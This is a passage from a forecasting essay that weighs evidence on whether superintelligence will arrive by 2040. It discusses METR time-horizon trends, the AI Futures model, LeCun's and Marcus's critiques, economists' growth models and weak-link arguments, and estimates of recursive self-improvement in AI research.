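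These rates are why singularitarians think 2040 leaves plenty of time. The next leading model METR measured, Claude Mythos Preview, reached about 16 hours in early 2026. A working year of 2,000 hours is 125 times as long, or seven more doublings. Agents would manage year-long tasks in mid-2028 if each doubling takes four months, and in 2030 if each takes seven. Even if real research is a hundred times harder than the benchmark suggests, agents would manage it in about 2034 at the slower rate. The calculation fails only if the trend slows a great deal, or if the length of the METR tasks an AI can complete isn't what separates it from a good researcher.

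METR can no longer measure the longest time horizons well. The confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from five to 66 hours because the model solved some of METR's hardest tasks, and Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration of early 2026 could be a statistical artifact. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) had already introduced a larger set of tasks, but even that set was nearly saturated, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). Choices in the analysis also matter more as models approach the limit of what a test can measure. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. In May 2026 METR added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

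The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids some of this problem by combining results from many benchmarks into a single scale, so harder tests can take over when models master the old ones. Epoch AI scores GPT-4 at about 126 in March 2023 and GPT-6 Astra at 167 in September 2026, with a rise of about 14 points a year since September 2024. The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reports a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of METR's 80% time horizon. Fourteen points a year would then mean a doubling roughly every four months. The agreement with METR isn't independent confirmation, because the rule comes from the same models that METR tested. But the ECI suggests progress continued after METR's tasks ran out.

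It is less certain that this pace will continue. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, predicts that it will slow in 2026 or 2027. Developers had been rapidly increasing their use of reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and learns from success, but they can't keep increasing it that fast once it takes up a sizable share of their computing budget.

Critics often point out that every exponential curve eventually flattens into an S-shape. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* accepts this but gives examples of people who announced the flattening too soon. Official forecasters repeatedly expected the growth of solar power to level off, but it continued. In early 2026 a Wharton team fitted a flattening curve to METR's data, and the next model landed far above it. These examples show that the date of a slowdown is hard to guess, but they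 don't show that it is far away. To estimate the date, a forecaster has to look at what drives the trend, and the limits on power and chips suggest that one of the main drivers will weaken in the early 2030s.

### How the AI Futures model works

Simple extrapolation leaves out the possibility that AI will change its own rate of progress. The AI Futures Project tries to include this effect in its model, which it runs many times with different settings to reflect the uncertainty. It admits that only some of the settings come from data and that the rest are intuitive guesses.

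**Automating coding.** The original version of the model, as the AI Futures Project describes it, starts from METR's trend. The forecasters guess how long a task an automated coder must be able to handle, and estimate the effective compute this would take. They then adjust for a possible slowdown in the growth of chips, investment and staff, which would delay the automated coder, and for AI's help with AI research, which brings it closer. They also allow for time horizons growing faster than exponentially, because a system that beats people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, which an exponential curve never reaches.

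**Automating research taste.** An automated coder can carry out experiments quickly, but somebody still has to decide which are worth running. The time from an automated coder to a SAR depends on how good the AI's research taste already is, how fast it improves, and how much computing power the company has. If computing power limits how many experiments the company can run, writing their code faster saves little time.

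**The feedback phase.** Once AI does all the research, the model compares how fast good ideas become harder to find with how fast AI gets better at finding them. If the second rate is higher, each doubling of AI's ability takes less time than the one before, even without more chips. Otherwise, progress slows until the company gets more computing power. In December 2025, Eli Lifland's simulations gave a 26% chance that superintelligence would follow an automated coder within a year, and a 43% chance within three years. He raised these to 30% and 60% in his overall judgment, partly because the model leaves out AI's effect on chip design and production.

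If the automated coder arrives by the early 2030s, superintelligence could take more than three years to follow and still arrive comfortably before 2040. The step from AI research to other fields is more doubtful. The model tracks skill at improving software and converts it into general ability using what its authors call a very rough translation, so it is much less informative about when a machine could design a trial of an aging drug than about when it could design a better language model.

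### How the November 2026 update reached 2027

The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR estimated a 1.9-fold speed-up at Anthropic since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If AI caused 80% of the increase, it multiplied the pace by 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or about 1.7, the figure Lifland and colleagues use. They then used six methods to estimate when a SAR would arrive.

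| What they extended | Date for a SAR | Main assumption or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Recent progress in AI's research taste, in a straight line | July or September 2027 | No further acceleration |
| Employees' own reports of how much AI adds to their work, exponentially | Mid-2028 | Employees may exaggerate |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 | No further acceleration |
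| Speed-up of software research per ECI point | December 2027, or July 2027 if AI gave no meaningful help a year earlier | The December date relies on employees' reports |
| Tom Davidson's simple model of self-improvement | Some time in 2027 | Better software alone can sustain the feedback |
| The full AI Futures model, keeping only simulations that match the 1.7 | Median of February 2027 | The rest of the model is sound |

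The six dates agree well, but they are not fully independent. Several depend on METR's estimate or on reports by Anthropic's employees, and nearly all concern a single company. Mother Jones reports that Anthropic redacted the most important data from METR's report on the grounds that it was proprietary. Outsiders therefore can't check the number on which much of the exercise depends.

The earliest date comes from the least convincing method. Lifland and colleagues kept only the existing simulation runs in which AI was speeding up progress by about 1.7 times in November 2026. In these runs, the median date for a SAR was February 2027. But so large a speed-up had been very unlikely under the model. That failed prediction suggests the model itself may be wrong, in which case its unusual runs are a poor guide to what happens next. In these runs, AI's research taste had also typically reached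 the level of a median researcher by September 2026. When the group also required a speed-up of 1.2 times in May 2026, the predicted dates moved later. The straight-line extrapolation is easier to defend, since it needs no further acceleration and still gives 2027.

The group lists wrong settings and structural faults among the possible reasons the model failed, and the first reason on the list concerns coding by systems that are close to being automated coders. The model's history also suggests this explanation. In December 2025 the group had moved its date for fully automated coding three to five years later than in its *AI 2027* scenario, in significant part because it had become less optimistic about how much AI would speed up research before that point. METR's report was about this kind of speed-up, and its estimate puts Anthropic five months ahead of the *AI 2027* schedule.

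Mowshowitz warns that small changes in how fast an exponential accelerates can move a predicted date a long way. It can move in either direction, as the group's own forecast did when it went from 2027 to the early 2030s and back. An error of several years would make a forecast for 2027 wrong, but it matters much less to a forecast for 2040.

### Doubts about language models

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, rejects the whole extrapolation. The French outlet Alliancy reported in September 2026 that he considers large language models, which learn mainly by predicting text, "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. He has argued for years that text contains little of what animals learn by seeing and acting, and that a system that produces its answer piece by piece accumulates errors. If each step has a probability e of an error the system can't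 repair, a task of n steps succeeds with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. If e is 1%, the probability of success is 37% for 100 steps and about 0.004% for 1,000.

The rise in time horizons is good evidence against this second argument. Agents now finish many hours of programming, so they must either make far fewer errors than before or repair most of the ones they make. The rise doesn't answer the first argument, because METR's tasks all take place on a computer. But LeCun thinks human-level AI is possible with a different design. The design behind today's language models dates from 2017, so there is time before 2040 for someone to develop another. If he is right, the forecasts for 2027 are worthless and the forecast for 2040 becomes a guess about when a new idea will work.

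In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus focuses on reliability. An agent that fails half the time would make a poor employee, and raising the required success rate from 50% to 80% cuts the best time horizon from about 16 hours to four. METR replies that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, so the stricter standard delays each milestone without changing the trend. An agent can also try again. If attempts were independent and someone could recognize a correct result, an agent with a 50% success rate would have a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts.

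METR's own data show the limit of that reply. On tasks close to GPT-5's time horizon, the agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Repeated attempts would help only with the mixed third, because many of the failures that lower the average come from a fixed inability to do a particular task, not from bad luck.

Marcus also attributes much of the recent progress to symbolic tools, such as code interpreters and programs that verify results, rather than to bigger models. This is a fair objection to the view that scale alone is enough, but it barely weakens premise 1, which covers progress from better methods as well as from more computing power.

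The critics' best evidence comes from real work. METR's tasks are self-contained, and a computer can score them. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, notes that they also involve no other people or agents, rarely require careful use of a limited resource, and seldom penalize mistakes. Using companies' internal data, Naam estimates that AI's 80% horizon, the length of research task it completes 80% of the time, is only about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The horizons implied by ECI scores are 41 and 33 times as long. He also finds that OpenAI's horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. The slower growth matters more than the short horizons, because if horizons doubled every few months, gaps that large would close in about two years.

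OpenAI's figures look better for longer tasks. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents did better in October than they had in March on tasks half as long, so the task length they could manage at a 23% success rate more than doubled in seven months. That is at least as fast as METR's long-run trend, although OpenAI estimates the success rates itself and the mix of tasks may have changed. Agents seem to be completing harder work while still failing unpredictably at easy work, roughly as Marcus describes. The results also vary by type of task. In one breakdown, the agents succeeded at 79% of jobs monitoring training runs but only 25% of jobs writing the code that runs finished models.

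Much of this variation may be due to how easily someone can check the result. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that time horizons are about 20 times as long as METR's on software tasks that are easy and cheap to verify, but only a third to half as long on typical internal tasks at AI companies. The gap on internal tasks is much smaller than Naam's, partly because Redwood uses the 50% standard and Naam the 80% one.

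The most impressive results of 2026 fit this pattern. Williams reports that AI produced a computer-checked proof that appears to solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. In November a mathematician at Anthropic announced that, working with Claude, he had proved another, the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 160 years. Others have since verified the proof independently. These results are strong evidence that language models can do more than recombine what people already know, and they support premise 3 in at least one field. But computers can't check a cure for aging or a theory of ethics in minutes, as they can a formal proof.

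Kokotajlo, who has been very unimpressed by most claims about the limits of current AI, said in December 2025 that two seemed especially plausible: that current systems don't keep learning on the job as people do, and that they need far more data than people do to learn something new. Both weaknesses matter most where examples are scarce and feedback is slow, as in a twenty-year program to stop human aging.

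## The economists' case for a low probability

An economist can accept that AI is improving quickly and still doubt that it will have changed much by 2040, because earlier technologies also improved quickly while growth rates in rich countries hardly changed. Skeptics add that new ideas keep getting harder to find, that the slowest tasks limit output, and that new technology takes decades to spread. Some of this reasoning bears on whether superintelligence will exist by 2040, but much of it concerns only how much superintelligence would raise output.

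### Steady growth through electricity and computing

Income per person in the United States has grown by about 2% a year since 1870. Americans adopted electric power, the internal combustion engine, antibiotics, semiconductors and the internet in that time, but none of these changed the long-run rate. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026), the Stanford economist Charles Jones notes that a desktop user now has 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s, but is not 100 million times as productive. In Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), the managing editor of the journal that published Jones's essay asks whether anyone in 1970 would have predicted that growth would stay at 2% if they had known how cheap computing would become.

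In a talk in May 2026, Jones suggested that the great inventions may have kept growth from slowing. AI could then be the latest such invention, and would keep growth at 2% for a while longer. He calls this view pessimistic but possible.

The growth record is good evidence against expecting faster growth just because a technology is impressive and widely useful, but it is weaker evidence about superintelligence. Jones argues that computers had a modest effect because people still had to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. A superintelligence would make those decisions too, which no technology since 1870 has done. The 2% growth rate isn't fixed either, since growth was far slower before the Industrial Revolution.

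### Ideas that cost more to find

Inventions also seem to take more effort than they used to. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and two colleagues found that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, use estimates from that study in a model of the whole economy. In simplified notation,

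growth rate of ideas = q × R / Q³

where Q is the stock of useful ideas, R is research effort and q is a constant. Each time the stock doubles, a further 1% improvement costs eight times as much effort. To keep ideas growing at 1% a year, the rate Jones and Tonetti assume for 2020, research effort has to grow by 3% a year and so double every 23 years. On this account, rich countries have kept growing steadily only because they put ever more people and money into research.

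Under the formula, fast progress is possible but requires much more research effort. A century of progress at 1% a year multiplies the stock of ideas by about 2.7. By the formula, that takes about 640 years of research at today's level of effort, so fitting it into a decade would take about 64 times today's effort. Forethought estimates that AI research effort could grow 25-fold in a year. At that rate, it would pass 64 times the human level less than two years after equaling it. If Forethought is even roughly right, the increasing difficulty of finding ideas would delay a century of progress by only a few years.

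But the formula assumes that doubling the effort doubles the discoveries. A million copies of one model may all have the same idea, or all have to wait for the same experiment. Skeptics need to explain what would hold up the extra researchers, and they can use the theory of weak links to do so.

### Weak links

The economist Michael Kremer named his theory of production after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. In his theory, a product may need dozens of steps to go right, and one bad step can ruin the rest. A slow step can similarly hold up a whole job, even when other steps get faster. *AI Economics* (2026) gives the example of a lawyer who drafts documents twice as fast but still has to meet clients and wait for court dates.

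William Baumol described the economy-wide version in the 1960s. When machines make some kinds of work cheaper, spending shifts toward work that hasn't become cheaper, such as nursing and teaching. The slow sectors then make up more of the economy and have more influence on its growth rate. Computing fits this pattern because falling prices have offset the growth in its use. Its share of American output stayed below 5% throughout the past 40 years, according to the chart Jones showed in his talk. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied Baumol's idea to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019). They concluded that the remaining human tasks could restrain growth, but that growth could still explode if AI took over all the work of producing both goods and ideas.

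A small example shows why both conclusions hold. Economists measure how easily one task can stand in for another with a number called the elasticity of substitution. If it is zero, tasks combine in fixed proportions, like the ingredients of a recipe. If it is one or more, the economy can do without any single task. Suppose it is 0.5 and all tasks carry equal weight. Total output is then

Y = 1 / (average of 1/yᵢ over all tasks)

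where yᵢ is the amount of task i that gets done. Start with every yᵢ equal to 1, so that Y is also 1. Now make a share s of the tasks infinitely productive. For those tasks 1/yᵢ falls to zero, while for the others it stays at 1. The average is therefore 1 − s, and

Y = 1 / (1 − s)

In this model, infinite productivity in half of all tasks only doubles output, and infinite productivity in nine tenths of them multiplies it by ten. A hundredfold productivity increase in half the tasks already multiplies output by 1.98, so going from there to infinite productivity adds only 1%. A better machine for tasks that machines already do well therefore adds almost nothing to output, however intelligent it is.

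If machines take over every task, the limit disappears because no slow tasks remain to hold back output. Making machines N times as productive at everything then makes output N times as large, however large N is. The economy can also use machines to build more machines, much faster than it can raise and train people. Going from 99% of tasks to 100% therefore matters far more than any earlier step.

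Even incomplete automation could raise growth dramatically while it was happening. A tenfold rise in output over 15 years is growth of about 17% a year. A hundredfold rise over the same period, which the formula gives for automating 99% of tasks, is about 36% a year. Growth economists call a one-time rise in output a level effect, as distinct from a lasting change in the growth rate. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, find that the level effect would be very large even if a tenth of tasks resisted cheap automation. The skeptical conclusion therefore depends on slow or limited automation as well as on weak links.

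The example also assumes that workers stay in their current tasks. If displaced workers can move to the remaining tasks, more of those tasks get done, and in the simplest version of the model, automating a share s of tasks multiplies output by 1/(1 − s)². Automating half the tasks would then multiply output by four, and automating nine tenths would multiply it by 100. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) warns that assuming workers can switch freely may give an aggressive forecast. How far workers could switch in practice is unclear. If AI replaced office work first, millions of accountants and programmers would have to move into jobs such as nursing and electrical work.

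### How much depends on one number

Jones and Tonetti apply the same reasoning to the real economy, measuring each group of tasks by its share of total costs rather than by the number of tasks. Software accounts for about 2% of American GDP. With an elasticity of 0.5, infinite software productivity would make the country about 2% richer. They estimate that all the cognitive work AI might do from a computer accounts for a third of GDP. With their preferred elasticity of 0.3, making that work infinitely productive would raise GDP by only 18%.

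The second result depends heavily on the elasticity. At 0.5, output rises by 50%, and at 0.75 it more than triples. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a review of American evidence that puts the elasticity between capital and labor at 0.45 to 0.87. In Jones and Tonetti's formula, that range gives anything from a 39% gain in output to a fifteenfold rise.

The high end of that range is probably too high for this purpose. When wages rise, firms can give whole tasks to machines, which makes capital and labor look easier to substitute for each other than the tasks themselves are. But even the lower half of the range leaves a lot of room. Past data also come from changes that were tiny compared with infinite cognitive labor, so nobody knows whether the elasticity would stay the same. An economy with unlimited engineers might redesign its products to need fewer of the things engineers can't supply.

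### Acemoglu's estimate and its critics

The best-known low estimate of AI's effect on productivity comes from Daron Acemoglu of MIT, who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics. In *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, Acemoglu (2025) uses a version of Hulten's theorem. Under the theorem, a small cost saving on one kind of work raises productivity across the economy by roughly the saving times that work's share of GDP. Acemoglu estimated the share of work that AI affects and the average saving, then multiplied them.

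Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, kept his formula but disputed what he put into it.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel, baseline | Aghion and Bunel, range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP in tasks exposed to AI | 19.9% | 60% | 18.5–68% |
| Share of those tasks where using AI pays | 23% | 50% | 23–80% |
| Average saving in labor costs | 27% | 40% | 27–40% |
| Labor's share of the cost of those tasks | 57% | 57% | 57% |
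| Productivity gain over ten years | 0.7% | 6.8% | 0.7–12.4% |
| Gain per year, in percentage points | 0.07 | 0.68 | 0.07–1.24 |

Aghion and Bunel's best objection is to the 23% in the second row, which comes from a study of computer vision at the prices of the time. Using it for a whole decade assumes that AI won't get cheaper. If costs fall by 22% a year, the same study implies that AI would be cost-effective in about half of the exposed tasks within ten years, and if they fall by 50% a year, in about 80%. Forethought's figure for the cost of running a model is a tenfold fall each year, which is much faster than either rate.

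Aghion and Bunel's higher figure for exposure is less secure. It comes from a study of the abilities each job requires, not of separate tasks, and they have to assume that the share of jobs' work it covers is close to a share of GDP. Their estimate of savings includes an experiment in which programmers gained 55.8%, which Acemoglu had left out because the task was too narrow.

Aghion and Bunel also tried a simpler method. They assumed that AI will do for productivity what earlier technologies did. A boost like the one from electricity in Europe in the 1920s would add 1.3 percentage points to annual productivity growth, and one like the American digital boom of the late 1990s and early 2000s would add 0.8. Both booms ended, and American productivity growth was lower after the digital boom than before it. A table in *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025) lists these estimates with others,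 including one of 2.5% from economists at the Bank for International Settlements, which is more than 30 times Acemoglu's figure.

These numbers aren't much use for predicting 2040 if AI keeps improving. The savings come from experiments with AI assistants from 2023 or earlier, which helped people write and answer customers. Acemoglu's formula also works only for small changes, since the weak-link effects it ignores grow with the size of the change. Both calculations leave out the possibility that AI will produce new ideas, and Aghion and Bunel acknowledge that their estimate may be a lower bound for this reason. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly argues that Acemoglu leaves out the channels that matter most. His estimate is reasonable for the narrow question of what early language models can do for the economy, but it doesn't help much in judging how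 likely superintelligence is.

### Diffusion and "normal technology"

Electricity took about 30 years to raise productivity in the United States and Europe because factories first had to be reorganized. As Aghion and Bunel explain, early electric factories kept the layout of a water mill, with machines lined up along one long turning shaft. Owners couldn't rearrange the factory around the flow of work until the 1910s, when small electric motors let each machine run on its own.

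Aghion and Bunel count the delay from the machine learning of the 1990s, which puts the gains from AI in the next few years. Counting from the release of ChatGPT in 2022 puts them in the 2050s. The analogy suggests that there will be a delay, but we can't use it to predict when the delay will end.

Jones also cites self-driving cars and radiology. Self-driving cars completed a desert race in 2005, and more than 20 years later they are still spreading. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, but reading scans was only one of their tasks, and there are now more radiologists than there were then, with higher pay.

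Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, defend a similar position. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed society profoundly, but over decades and under human control. They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and adoption. New methods can appear every few months, but a hospital or a bank has to find out where a product fails before trusting it with anything important, and then change how its staff work. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that machines could outperform skilled people with good tools on many real-world tasks by as much as chess programs outperform grandmasters.

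The last claim bears most directly on superintelligence, and it has become harder to defend since AI began helping to settle famous problems in mathematics. The claim about diffusion has held up better. Williams, who recently interviewed Narayanan, still counted him in November 2026 among the "responsible" skeptics, who accept that AI is improving fast and that machines could in principle do whatever minds do. Williams is broadly sympathetic to them, but he thinks their arguments show at most that singularitarians are wrong about speed and scale. On that reading, the normal technology view has become a view about pace, and its defenders could accept a superintelligence that arrives late and spreads slowly.

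Scott Alexander replies on Astral Codex Ten that AI capabilities may advance faster than businesses adopt them. Personal computers took about 20 years to reach most of the jobs where they were invaluable. Alexander gives an even chance that AI will take less than ten years to go from being able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs to doing half of them, and a 25% chance that it will take less than three. Companies that adopted computers had to hire people to install, secure and maintain them, but a sufficiently capable AI could do all that itself. Regulation could still slow adoption, though he notes that it delayed even the robo-taxi company Waymo by only about five years. He also gives an even chance that AI smarter than the top human geniuses will arrive within four years of AI reaching the 90% mark, so in most of the scenarios he imagines, superhuman AI exists before businesses have finished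 adopting human-level AI.

### When economic growth would explode

Several growth theorists have worked out what explosive growth would require. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2020), Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek survey models of two mechanisms. In one, AI lets capital replace labor in producing goods. Machines can then produce more machines, and the slow growth of the human workforce no longer limits output. In the other, AI takes over the production of ideas, so capital improves as well as multiplies. The growth rate can rise without limit if the second mechanism is strong enough to outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas.

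Erdil and Besiroglu's case for explosive growth depends mainly on AI that can substitute broadly for human labor. In standard growth theory, doubling the workers, machines and buildings doubles output, and the better ideas that a bigger economy produces raise it further. Today, investing more can't double the number of workers, so the feedback from higher output to further growth is weak. Companies could add AI workers as fast as they could buy chips, which would restore that feedback. They consider explosive growth plausible with such AI but think high confidence is unwarranted, partly because of regulation and physical bottlenecks. A system that could do only office work, however brilliant, might not substitute for human labor broadly enough.

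Jones and Tonetti express the strength of the feedback as a single number, Φ. It measures how far extra output, by paying for research and so for more automation, leads to further growth. It depends on the cost of new ideas, the speed at which machines improve, and the share of income that goes to capital. If Φ is below one, and some tasks always remain for people but their share shrinks toward zero, long-run growth in income per person settles at

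growth = Φ × n / (1 − Φ)

where n is the growth rate of the population. If Φ is above one, growth keeps accelerating.

In the first of two cases, meant to represent business as usual, AI continues the pattern of automation seen across American business since 1950, and Φ is 0.95. With population growth of 1% a year, long-run growth comes to 19%. But the economy approaches that rate very slowly. Growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075, and people in 2060 are just 13% richer than they would have been on the old trend.

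In the second case, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, and Φ is about two. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. The model's incomes become infinite before 2060, which means only that its equations stop describing anything real. In the version Jones presented in May, less than two months later, the growth rate for 2040 had risen to 13%. If people must always do even 3% of tasks, incomes never become infinite in either case, and growth eventually falls back toward the rate at which people improve, which Jones and Tonetti set at 0.5% a year.

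These results rest on uncertain measurements. To measure the past pace of automation, Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate how many of them machines did each year, a method they call "heroic". In their main estimate for American business, machines improve at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people do. If the true pace of automation was half of ChatGPT's estimate, that minimum drops to 0.1 points.

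The model's structure may also understate what AI could do. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) points out that new ideas in the model improve all tasks in a fixed pattern, while real companies would have strong reasons to focus their inventions on whichever task was holding them up. The model doesn't distinguish ideas about AI from other ideas, so it can't represent AI that improves itself. It also leaves out a stock of digital workers that investment could expand, which Erdil and Besiroglu think would make growth explode. The same post acknowledges that suggesting such extensions is much easier than building a model with them.

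Economists are therefore divided over how much growth highly capable AI would bring, and the survey by Karger and colleagues found that experts disagree more about this than about the pace of AI progress. Jones thinks it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence will speed up growth, but he sees weak links as a reason for delay. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) finds much of Jones's argument sensible but expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, because it expects automation to come earlier than Jones allows for.

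### Whether slow growth would count against the machines

If output is still growing at 2% or 3% a year in 2040, as the economists expect, that would be strong evidence against the use reading, under which the results of the three feats have already spread. General-purpose atomically precise manufacturing, for example, should remove many of the slow physical steps that limit output, so growth could hardly stay at 2% for long after ordinary firms owned such factories.

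If superintelligence is defined by capability, slow growth would be much weaker evidence against it. Jones and Tonetti find that if machines did a third of the economy's work with infinite productivity, GDP would rise by only 18%. Spread over 15 years, that adds 1.1 percentage points to annual growth. An economist who accepts this result can't also treat slow growth as good evidence that such machines don't exist, because in her model growth would be slow with or without them.

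An invented example shows the size of the effect. A forecaster starts with a 30% chance that a machine capable of the three feats will exist by the end of 2040. She thinks growth would stay below 5% until then in 97% of the futures without such a machine and in 70% of the futures with one, since it might arrive late or its owners might restrict it. If growth stays below 5%, her 30% should fall to about 24%. If she puts more weight on the bottleneck argument and raises the 70% to 90%, it should fall only to about 28%, because slow growth would then be weaker evidence against the machine.

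The three feats would also affect GDP unevenly. A machine that settled the dispute over free will would add almost nothing to it. Conversable Economist suggests that AI could improve human well-being more through health than through output, perhaps giving the average person several more decades of good health. GDP would count what patients paid for the treatment and whatever extra work they did. If the treatment was cheap and most patients spent the added years in retirement, even such a major medical advance might barely raise GDP growth.

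Commentators often overlook this difference between capability and output. In *Superintelligence soon*, Pethokoukis (2026) argues that the economic argument in *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's sequel to *AI 2027*, is weak "even if you buy the technological argument". That is a good reason to distrust the scenario's account of the economy, but it does not change the probability of superintelligence.

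The economists' arguments can still lower that probability in less direct ways. Building better AI takes chips, power stations and a lot of money, and investors will stop paying if customers adopt the products too slowly. Slow diffusion in the early 2030s could therefore delay the training runs that superintelligence depends on. Laboratories have weak links, just as factories do. If each trial takes ten years, even a brilliant machine might not be able to cure aging in twenty. AI research is itself a kind of production, in which ideas may become harder to find and a million automated researchers may have to share the same chips.

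## Whether AI research will feed on itself

Better AI can do more research, but ideas get harder to find. The balance between these two effects determines whether a million automated researchers would speed up AI progress or mostly wait for chips. Growth economists compare the effects with a single number, r, and much of the dispute over recursive self-improvement is about whether r is above or below one.

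### The growth condition

Let A be the level of AI software, meaning how much useful work a company can get out of a fixed stock of chips. A training method that gets the same result from half the computation doubles A. Let S be the research effort that goes into software. Then

growth rate of A = c × S^λ × A^(−β)

where c is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps. If it is one, twice the effort brings twice the progress, and if it is lower, some of the extra researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find.

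While people do the research, S grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once AI does all of it, S rises with A, because better software allows more AI researchers, or more capable ones, to run on the same chips. If S is proportional to A, the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ − β). It rises with A only if λ is larger than β, which means r = λ/β is above one.

With λ = 1 and r = 1.2, β is about 0.83, and each doubling of A takes 2^(−0.17), or 0.89, times as long as the one before. With r = 0.8, β is 1.25 and each doubling takes 1.19 times as long. These small differences compound over ten doublings, which multiply A about a thousandfold.

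| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Ten doublings, if the first takes six months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 3.1 years |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 5 years |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 12.3 years |

Doubling every six months is slightly faster than today's pace, since Forethought's figure for algorithms implies a doubling time of about seven and a half months. At r = 1.2, the doubling time shrinks so quickly that infinitely many doublings would fit into less than five years. That is impossible, so r must eventually fall below one as software approaches the best the chips allow.

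If AI takes over all software research at the start of 2028, the thousandfold improvement arrives in early 2031 with an r of 1.2 and in the spring of 2040 with an r of 0.8. Both dates assume no new chips. An r below one rules out an intelligence explosion driven by software alone, but still allows a great deal of progress by 2040.

### Estimates of r and the limit on experiments

If software and research effort have both grown steadily, r is the number of times software doubled for each doubling of effort. Its value depends on what counts as effort. A company's software might double 1.6 times a year while its research staff doubles once and its computing power for experiments doubles twice. In that case, r is 1.6 if effort means staff, but 0.8 if it means computing power.

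The better data come from older kinds of software. In *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho estimated r at about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish and above one for image recognition, with wide margins of error. Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought used a range of 0.4 to 3.6, with a middle value of 1.2, in *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025). If r is 0.4, each doubling takes nearly three times as long as the last, and if r is 3.6, it takes about three fifths as long. The middle value slightly favors acceleration, but the range is too wide for it to be strong evidence.

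Limited computing power could lower r further. Researchers learn which methods work by training models, so automated researchers would need chips for experiments as well as to run themselves. Suppose S depends equally on labor and computing power, so that doubling labor alone multiplies S by only 1.41. With a fixed stock of chips, a software feedback loop increases only labor, so an r of 1.2 measured while both inputs were growing falls to 0.6. If the two inputs instead combine in fixed proportions, extra labor soon adds nothing.

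*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, 2025) estimates how well labor can replace computing power, using data on four AI companies from 2014 to 2024. In one version of the model, the elasticity of substitution was about 2.6, so researchers could easily make up for a shortage of chips. In the other, which assumes that experiments must grow along with the largest models, it was about zero. The data are therefore consistent with either a runaway feedback loop or almost no feedback, depending on whether small experiments can show what will work at full scale.

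Better software also reduces the computation each experiment needs, so a fixed stock of chips can run more experiments as A rises, and a very good researcher wastes fewer of them. Both are reasons to doubt that the proportions are fixed, although neither helps much if the only convincing test of a new method is a training run that takes months.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Data from inside a company that already uses AI heavily for research could narrow this range. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined the company's benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of headcount and computing power, staff surveys and internal forecasts. The results are in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

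The estimate of a 1.9-fold speed-up since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) is based on scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Those scores rose about as much in one year as in the previous two. METR is confident that training computation didn't start growing faster. It is much less certain of its guess that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, and it thinks other causes probably played a large role in late 2025.

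If computation keeps growing at its old pace, an overall speed-up of 1.9 requires software to improve about three times as fast as before. In Forethought's figures for the whole field, training computation grows 4.5-fold a year, and better algorithms triple what each unit of it achieves. Effective compute therefore doubles about 3.8 times a year, with 2.2 of the doublings coming from computation and 1.6 from software. Moving 1.9 times as fast requires 7.1 doublings a year, so if computation still supplies 2.2, software has to supply almost five. This is a rough calculation, and Anthropic's own mix may differ. But it explains why METR expected any strong acceleration to be surprising, and why anyone who credits AI with most of this one has to believe that AI is helping researchers a lot.

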